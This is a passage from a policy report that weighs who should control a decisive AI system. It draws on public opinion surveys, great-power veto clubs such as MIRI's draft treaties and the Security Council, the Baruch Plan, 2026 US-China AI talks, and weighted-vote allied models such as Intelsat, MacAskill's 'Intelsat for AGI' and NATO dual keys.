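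Delegates rated regional organisations as more legitimate than global ones. They also gave higher legitimacy ratings to organisations that gave access to non-state actors and to those whose members deliberated instead of just bargaining. Regional membership, deliberation and an autonomous secretariat all went with better ratings for problem-solving. Universal membership therefore did not bring higher perceived legitimacy, at least among insiders. The survey is weak evidence about a decisive AI system, because delegates were judging bodies they had already joined and because regional organisations may have easier jobs.

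Studies suggest that ordinary citizens care about both procedure and results. In a 2023 chapter, Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about seven international organisations, including the United Nations Security Council. Information about how an organisation made decisions and about how well it performed both changed beliefs about its legitimacy. An earlier survey experiment in four countries, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, concluded that it would be misguided to reduce the sources of legitimacy to any single quality. A group of key holders that offered only competence or only representation would probably struggle to win acceptance, though experiments about familiar organisations can't establish how people would react to one with power over everybody.

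### Who the public wants in control

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey that came fairly close to asking who should hold the keys. The institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and gave them short definitions of the technologies. When it asked who should determine the trajectory of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national government agencies a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing AI fourth. About half of respondents favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

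These answers are hard to turn into a list of key holders. No international scientific organisation has the power to control AI companies, and respondents may have imagined an advisory panel or a laboratory rather than a body that could overrule governments. Deciding how a technology develops is also different from deciding how to use a finished system against other countries.

The same survey found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Because this figure combines "not yet" with "never", it does not mean that 64% want nobody to control such a system. The institute reports the two answers separately for expert-level AI, where 17% said never and 40% said that development should stop until researchers could prove it safe and controllable.

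American polls from autumn 2026 found little trust in companies. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The first question was only about companies, so it doesn't show whether the same voters would accept a government project. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 74% of adults in a national survey had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

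Most Americans want their government to act on AI, but many disapprove of how it is acting. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, in which people generally wanted companies and government to manage AI together. Most respondents also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so their support for shared management at home does not imply support for sharing keys with China.

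Fewer surveys cover other countries. Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States) on 13 to 15 September 2026. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that its development should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Regulating chatbots is a much smaller task than controlling a decisive system, and the survey question does not show whether people wanted a national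 or an international authority.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that attitudes to AI have many sides and that AI itself is a shifting concept, so any single percentage is an unreliable guide to policy. Support for a pause was 64% among Americans when the Future of Life Institute tied it to proof of safety, but no higher than 51% in any of the six countries Public First surveyed, where respondents could instead choose to continue for the sake of great benefits. The surveys were a year apart, so wording may explain only part of the gap. All the respondents live in rich democracies, several of which could expect a key or an ally with one. The opinions of people in countries likely to have neither would be much better evidence of whether a roster of key holders could win acceptance.

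## A club of great powers with vetoes

The smallest serious roster is a club of great powers in which every member has a veto, and most countries would have no key. A club of the United States and China would have a 2-of-2 rule, and a club of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would have a 5-of-5 rule. Other states might also sit on the club's council, but any great power could block a decision.

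### Who would belong

A state might earn a place because it could build a decisive system, could wreck one that others build, or controls something the builders need. Only the United States and China clearly qualify as builders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Russia and the other nuclear-armed states would qualify because they could wreck a project. Taiwan and the Netherlands would qualify as suppliers, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC uses.

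Existing clubs avoid arguments about criteria by fixing their membership at a date. The UN Charter names five victors of 1945 as permanent members of the Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967, which gives the same five. A fixed date makes membership clear, but the list becomes outdated. India, the most populous country and a nuclear power, has no permanent seat, and any of the five could veto the Charter amendment that would give it one.

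### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their proposed agreement would ban superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

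An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. Council decisions require consensus, and a proposal without it lapses. The technical body can act faster because it can update most definitions and safeguards without the council's prior approval, though either council member can veto the changes.

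The same principle applies at the data centre, where a training run above the lower threshold needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Both countries also use their own intelligence services to look for cheating, so neither has to rely on the technical body's findings.

Other parties have no vote, though the council can invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. It can also admit new members, presumably by consensus, which would let each founder keep out the other's allies. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states to join only if it suits their interests, and they leave the final membership to bargaining. They defend the small council by arguing that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change.

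They admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to prevent such a system for now, but it would be a much weaker reason to let two governments operate one.

### A council of fifteen

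A draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same purpose but a very different voting rule. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. The Security Council's permanent members would hold five seats, and all the treaty's parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions.

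The council resembles the Security Council, but no member has a veto. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve an inspection. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds vote. The council first seeks consensus on matters of substance. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides.

A permanent seat in this draft guarantees only a voice and a vote. With all fifteen members present, eight votes pass an ordinary decision. The ten elected members could remove the Director-General even if all five great powers objected. The five could not stop business by walking out either, because the remaining ten would meet the two-thirds quorum.

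Aarne and Petrie's argument about approvers suggests that the great powers would refuse these terms. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers some evidence against this. Its Executive Council has no vetoes, yet all five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the organisation. In 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks, and Russia stayed in. Great powers can apparently accept being outvoted about inspections, but losing a vote on an order to a decisive system would matter much more to them.

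### From preventing a system to using one

Both drafts contain rules for preventing superintelligence but none for directing it. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the ban, but do not say who would give the project instructions.

Deadlock would have different effects in a joint project than under a ban. Under a ban, if the two members can't agree to relax a limit, the limit stays, which is the cautious result. In a joint project, disagreement about a task leaves the system idle, which is usually tolerable, though perhaps not if a hostile rival is about to finish its own system. But disagreement about whether to halt a running system leaves it running. The consensus rule therefore works well for setting tasks and amending the model specification, but badly for stopping the system.

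The paired inspectors also carry over, since a project could require an American and a Chinese officer to approve each task. The technical body whose work either side can veto carries over too. The exit rule is harder to adapt. A state that wants to leave the agreement gives 12 months' notice, during which the others may ensure it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. They could take back chips, but the departing state's engineers would still know how the joint system works. The drafts also have no rule for dividing what a decisive system would produce, because they were written with the expectation that no such system would exist.

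The arrangement has a further gap when a member of the club cheats. The two-member council would seem to need the accused state's own vote to make a formal finding against it. The agreement therefore authorises parties to act on their own when they have credible evidence, first with sanctions and then, in an emergency or after other means fail, with narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility. The council reviews the use of force, but the attacker would also have a seat on it. Between the United States and China, enforcement would depend on how far one nuclear power was willing to go against the other.

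### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced the same problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The plan is the closest precedent for joint control of a decisive AI system, because the Authority would have run the dangerous plants itself.

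Much of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the State Department that spring. The report proposed spreading the plants among several countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning, time to respond and plants of their own. The report relied on this warning and proposed no system of punishment.

Baruch added a provision that violators would face swift and certain penalties, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to remove the Security Council veto for this purpose only. Acheson thought the provision was almost certain to put off the Russians. He also thought it gained nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

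Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would follow. He refused any change to the veto. The United States could count on most of the votes in the UN of 1946, so Moscow saw an authority it could not veto as an American body with access to Soviet mines and factories. It also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else opened up to inspection. In December the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no veto would operate inside the inspection bodies, but he kept it for the Security Council.

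At the end of that month the Commission approved its report, based on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote changed nothing, because the Soviet Union, the only state likely to build a rival bomb soon, had not supported it. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work, and 14 months later it tested a bomb.

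The veto was not the main cause of the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused foreign inspection under any voting rule. Truman did not want to give up the bomb until he was sure that nobody else could make one. The episode is better evidence about timing than about vetoes. A leader that offers to share control asks its rivals to accept inspection while it still holds the weapon, so they have good reason to suspect that it will never give the weapon up.

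### The Security Council's record

The Security Council is the only club of great powers with vetoes that has worked for decades. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled its voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. When smaller states, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto at San Francisco that spring, the great powers answered that there would be no organisation without it. They had in mind the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Japan, Germany and Italy left. No great power has left the United Nations, which is the best argument for the veto.

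The veto does not apply to procedural questions. By the end of 2025 the Soviet Union and then Russia had cast more than 120 vetoes, the United States more than 80, Britain about 30, and France and China fewer than 25 each. Totals vary somewhat by counting method. Britain and France have not used theirs since December 1989.

Vetoes in the Council cluster where a permanent member or its ally is in trouble, though they may look rare beside the more than 2,700 resolutions it has adopted. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by September 2025 the United States had vetoed six calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. A count of vetoes also leaves out drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expected a veto.

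In the United Nations' first decade, Soviet vetoes often kept out new members, since admission needs the Security Council's recommendation. The deadlock ended in 1955 with a package deal that admitted sixteen states at once, some friendly to each side. A club that controlled a decisive system could expect similar fights over membership.

The same veto rule has produced different results over time. The Security Council adopted fewer than 650 resolutions by the end of 1989 and has adopted more than 2,000 since, mostly because the Cold War ended. It can also act quickly. In August 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. It voted on the invasion of Ukraine a day after that began, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

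The effect of a veto largely depends on what happens when members cannot agree. In March 2024 Russia alone voted against renewing the UN Security Council's panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later. The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme had the opposite default. After a complaint, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore them but not to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Only four members voted for continued relief, and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China do not recognise them. A club could protect inspections in the same way by letting them continue until all its members agreed to end them.

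### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two most likely members of a club, began to talk about AI risk in 2026, though neither has offered the other any control over a decisive AI system. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

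Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to create a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side says they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

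The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

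In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, the text of which the Treasury released (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026), Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

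Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, which it gives no terms for and which is best treated as unconfirmed. At the wider APEC meeting,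 Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

MIRI's summary includes a timetable that helps measure this progress. In the first stage, the two countries renounce uses of AI such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. In the second, they open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. An incident channel belongs to the second stage, so a shared veto over anything is still several steps away, and a shared system is further off.

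### Two rivals, one system

If each holder has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, as assumed earlier, a club of two would block 19% of needed actions, less than half the share that a club of five would block. But the two most likely members are rivals, and if each refuses four times in ten, they would block 64% of needed actions, even though they could consult within hours.

Rivalry also makes the club attractive, since neither member would let the other use the system against it. But outsiders are safe only as long as the two do not strike a bargain at their expense, and hostile powers have done so before. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, sworn enemies, divided eastern Europe in a secret protocol within days of opening serious negotiations. Adding a third rival doesn't necessarily help, because three governments with little trust in each other can still agree to curb a body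 that can hold leaders to account. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen, their joint declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and said that the International Criminal Court must respect the limits of its authority, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of the three countries belongs to the court, which has a warrant out for Putin's arrest.

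Such understandings may also be fragile. Trump told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But a key belongs to an office, and the next person to hold that office may not have the same friendship with the other leader.

The club does worst on legitimacy. The United States and China have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and the five permanent members have about a quarter. If only voters in free elections can authorise a key holder, only the United States, Britain and France qualify, with about 6% of humanity. The two leading builders need nobody's permission to stop their own projects, but that does not give them the authority to use a decisive system on everyone else or to decide who may have chips.

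The rivalry already affects outsiders. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The five listed countries had no vote on the rule and would have no veto in a club of two or five great powers.

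## A leading state and its allies with weighted votes

A leading state can share control with its allies and still keep most of the votes. The United States did this in 1964 when it founded Intelsat with other countries, mostly allies, to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Each member of Intelsat had votes in proportion to its share of the investment, which was based on its expected use of the satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The treaty's own list, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%, which must be right because the other eighteen shares add up to 39%. Everyone's share shrank as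 new countries joined, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17%, so the American share could never fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%.

The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it could not, a majority of votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could pass them with its own votes. But a quorum required 8.5 more votes than the largest member had, so other members had to attend.

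For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the American votes by at least 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the European members could block a decision if they all refused to support it. If the committee had not settled certain urgent matters after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply without Europe. At first, then, Europe could delay these urgent decisions but not stop them. No coalition could ever pass an important decision without the United States.

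### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system by itself. According to Forethought, COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. But the United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system would have undermined that aim. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained as a bloc instead.

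The Europeans won a promise that the members would renegotiate the terms within a few years. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% no matter how much the United States used the system, took management away from COMSAT, and made it easier for regions to set up their own satellites.

The United States could have prevented this by rejecting the new terms, which would have left the old agreement in force. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new terms needed the approval of two thirds of the existing members, holding at least two thirds of the shares. The United States still held more than half the shares. Intelsat is therefore evidence that a leading state may keep a promise to give up control.

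How well that evidence applies to AI depends on whether the leader expects its lead to last. In 1964 all parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States mainly wanted control over early choices such as the type of satellite. A lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to make the same trade.

The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971. Under its founding agreement, as amended in 1996, each member has one vote, and two thirds of those voting can decide if the members do not all agree. Members could use Soviet satellite channels free of charge until the end of 1973. Intersputnik stayed small, so equal votes and free service did not make up for its late start and weaker technology. The Soviet Union also had little need for an international system, because most of its long-distance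 communications were domestic. A state shut out of a decisive AI system would have much stronger reasons to build a rival.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill uses this history to design a joint project he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which would join because the semiconductor industry depends on them. The same reasoning applies to Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

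The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A further 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries would have votes. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford.

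A simple majority would settle ordinary matters. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and which constraints to put on its specification. One such constraint should stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

MacAskill calls the note a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not plan to develop it further. In a footnote to the version Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that he has become more hesitant about an international project since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

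### Who could outvote whom

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone, so the other eight founders would in practice be excluded from those decisions. It could also block any major decision alone, because major decisions need 66.7% of the votes and the rest of the world would have at most 48%.

The note is unclear about which equity carries votes, so it is also unclear whether the United States could pass major decisions alone. Companies have no votes, and some of the equity would remain unsold at first. The proposal also doesn't settle whether countries in good standing could vote with the equity they receive for free.

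| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Could the US alone reach two thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | No |
| 77 points (companies hold the 23 points on sale, or nobody has bought them yet) | 67.5% | Yes |
| 67 points (the 10 points for countries in good standing carry no votes either) | 77.6% | Yes |

In the middle case, the American share would fall below two thirds once other governments had bought slightly more than one point. If all 100 points carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67% of the vote, just enough to pass a major decision on their own.

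MacAskill's summary includes another safeguard, which requires at least two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so any four could block a decision. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the eight smaller founders together could not block a decision with their 15% of the votes, because the United States could find the votes it needed among other investors and countries in good standing. The same majority could amend the treaty. The influence of Britain or Japan over a decisive system would therefore depend largely on whether the treaty included the rule about founding members.

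With that sentence included, the rule does well in the probability model. Suppose, as before, that each founder independently has a one-in-ten chance of approving an abuse and a one-in-ten chance of refusing a needed action. Acting alone, the United States would commit the abuse with probability 0.1. If five of its eight allies must also agree, that probability falls to about 0.00004, while the chance of blocking a needed action rises only from 0.1 to about 0.105. But the allies might not judge independently, especially those that rely on the United States for defence. If the allies follow its lead one time in five, the probability of abuse rises to 0.02.

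### Split weights and shared kill switches

MacAskill backs up the voting rules with two physical safeguards against the United States seizing the project after it succeeds. One is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing, in which the secret is a point on a curve and each holder receives a different point on it. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine the curve and reveal the secret, but five reveal nothing about it. With nine founders holding one point each, any six could decrypt the weights.

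The other safeguard is a kill switch on the data centres, half of which would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to it. If any one of them could shut down all the data centres, and each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so needlessly in a crisis, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the arrangement. He mentions a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would make a false alarm less damaging, but if the United States owned half the chips, it could keep using them after every ally had left.

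The draft treaty has no founders' rule, split weights or kill switch. It would therefore give the allies very little power to stop the United States, though they would get money, information and a seat on the board.

### The case for admitting only democracies

MacAskill's main argument for a coalition of democracies is that each member will worry that another might use the system against it, so members will insist on checks and balances when they write the rules. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators, so a group's median leader is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, the chance that five or more did would be about 2%.

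That calculation assumes one vote per leader. A member with 52% of the votes always holds the median vote, so the chance stays at 20% on ordinary matters. The argument that members will demand checks is more convincing, if they have something to bargain with. The allies are in a better position to bargain than they were in 1964, because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Asian chip factories to build advanced AI. MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before they approach Washington.

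MacAskill also thinks democracies are more likely than authoritarian states to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. A coalition would avoid the deadlocks of the Security Council and make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments than a project run by the United Nations. Forethought also doubts that a worldwide democracy would be much better than a coalition. MacAskill acknowledges that his coalition would be less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war.

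His plan is not strictly limited to democracies. China could buy equity, and if it bought the whole 23% on sale, it would have a large say but not the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. The draft treaty names its founders and does not make democracy a condition of membership, so it has no procedure for a founder that stops being a democracy. That omission would matter most if the member with 52% of the votes stopped being one.

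### Objections from the people left out

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. The United States, with about 4%, would have more than half the equity. India, with more than a sixth of the population, would automatically get about 1% of the equity and could buy more. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

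People in the excluded countries have reason to doubt that democracies would restrain themselves abroad. Britain was a democracy when it ruled India without the consent of Indians, and the Netherlands was one when it fought to keep Indonesia in the late 1940s. Voters in both countries could remove their governments, but that did not protect people who had no vote. A coalition of democracies could likewise mistreat people outside it while treating its own citizens well.

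Indian governments made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. They refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to others. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". India tested nuclear weapons that year and has never signed the treaty. This position was fairly popular in India, a democracy, so a state may reject exclusion even if it shares the founders' form of government.

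The usual reply is that if the United States would otherwise build the system alone, giving eight allies some power over major decisions would be better for Indians and Indonesians too. That is probably true if the founders' rule survives into the treaty. This argument gives outsiders a reason to prefer the project to a purely American one, but not a reason to accept its authority over them.

### A partnership in which only the leader decides

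Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge expects allies to have even less formal power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a joint megaproject that would bring together the US government, allied democracies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies pay for different levels of access, and a private contractor does most of the work. He notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and rising costs.

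The partnership would first order the next generation of AI chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, it would build a larger cluster with each new generation of chips. Eventually chipmakers could sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it, to draw private developers in without a ban. Allies would use the finished models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country would run copies under supervision.

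Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding. He thinks any of these might deadlock the partnership or let it outvote the United States, so Washington would more likely decide after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object to plans, and withdraw, but they would not share control of the system.

Belfield ranks the allied project above both a private project and a purely national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, relations with adversaries, and resistance to misuse. He ranks it between them on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. One reason he gives for favoring the allied project is that an adversary would fear a surprise attack less, because it would be hard to bring several governments and companies into the plan secretly. Allies could provide this benefit without formal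 votes, as long as they had people inside the project who would notice such a plan.

The allies' threat to withdraw is most useful while the project still needs their money, chips and researchers. Belfield suggests that they could even start their own project, combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian talent. But he doubts they would, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. He also proposes putting the clusters on American soil, so an ally that left once they were running would take little with it.

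### Whether the leader would keep to the rules

People who doubt American restraint can point to the last time the United States built a decisive weapon with allied help. Belfield writes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the wartime Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions. Britain did, however, have a formal veto over the bomb's use. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent, and British representatives gave that consent in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima.

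The Quebec Agreement did not last long after the bomb worked. In 1946 Congress prohibited sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the bomb's use in return for limited technical cooperation. By then it had secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The agreement was a wartime understanding that Congress had never approved, so a public treaty might have held better. But Britain lost its veto when the United States no longer needed its help, and the leading state in an allied AI project could also stop needing its partners.

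### NATO's dual keys

Allies have often accepted a share in controlling a weapon whose use the leading state can veto. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire an armed missile without the other. Italy and Turkey accepted Jupiter missiles on similar terms. In a war today, aircraft from several NATO countries could still drop American nuclear bombs, but only if the American president released them.

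A dual key is a 2-of-2 rule, so the ally can block a launch it opposes from that launcher. The United States could still fire other missiles, however, and the ally had no say in what happened to the dual-key weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government.

Britain later accepted American missiles without a dual key. When cruise missiles arrived in 1983, opposition politicians demanded a British key, especially after the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, against Margaret Thatcher's advice. Her government relied on a 1952 understanding that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. An ally that trusts the leading state may accept a promise of consultation, even when many of its citizens want a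 firmer guarantee.

### The Multilateral Force

The United States also offered its allies a jointly owned nuclear fleet. The Eisenhower administration proposed this Multilateral Force in 1960, and by 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews drawn from several countries on each ship. The participants would share the cost. The main participants, including the United States, would have to agree before any missile was fired, so the United States kept its veto. American officials hinted that Europeans might gain control of the fleet if Europe united, much as Intelsat's founders promised to revise its terms.

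France had tested its own bomb in 1960 and refused to take part in the proposed fleet. Britain, which was buying Polaris missiles for its own submarines, was unenthusiastic and suggested a different force in 1964. West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, was the keenest supporter and was willing to pay a large part of the cost. A trial with a mixed crew on an American destroyer went well enough, so the difficulty was political. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964. The Soviet Union strongly opposed giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons, so the end of the plan made it easier to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

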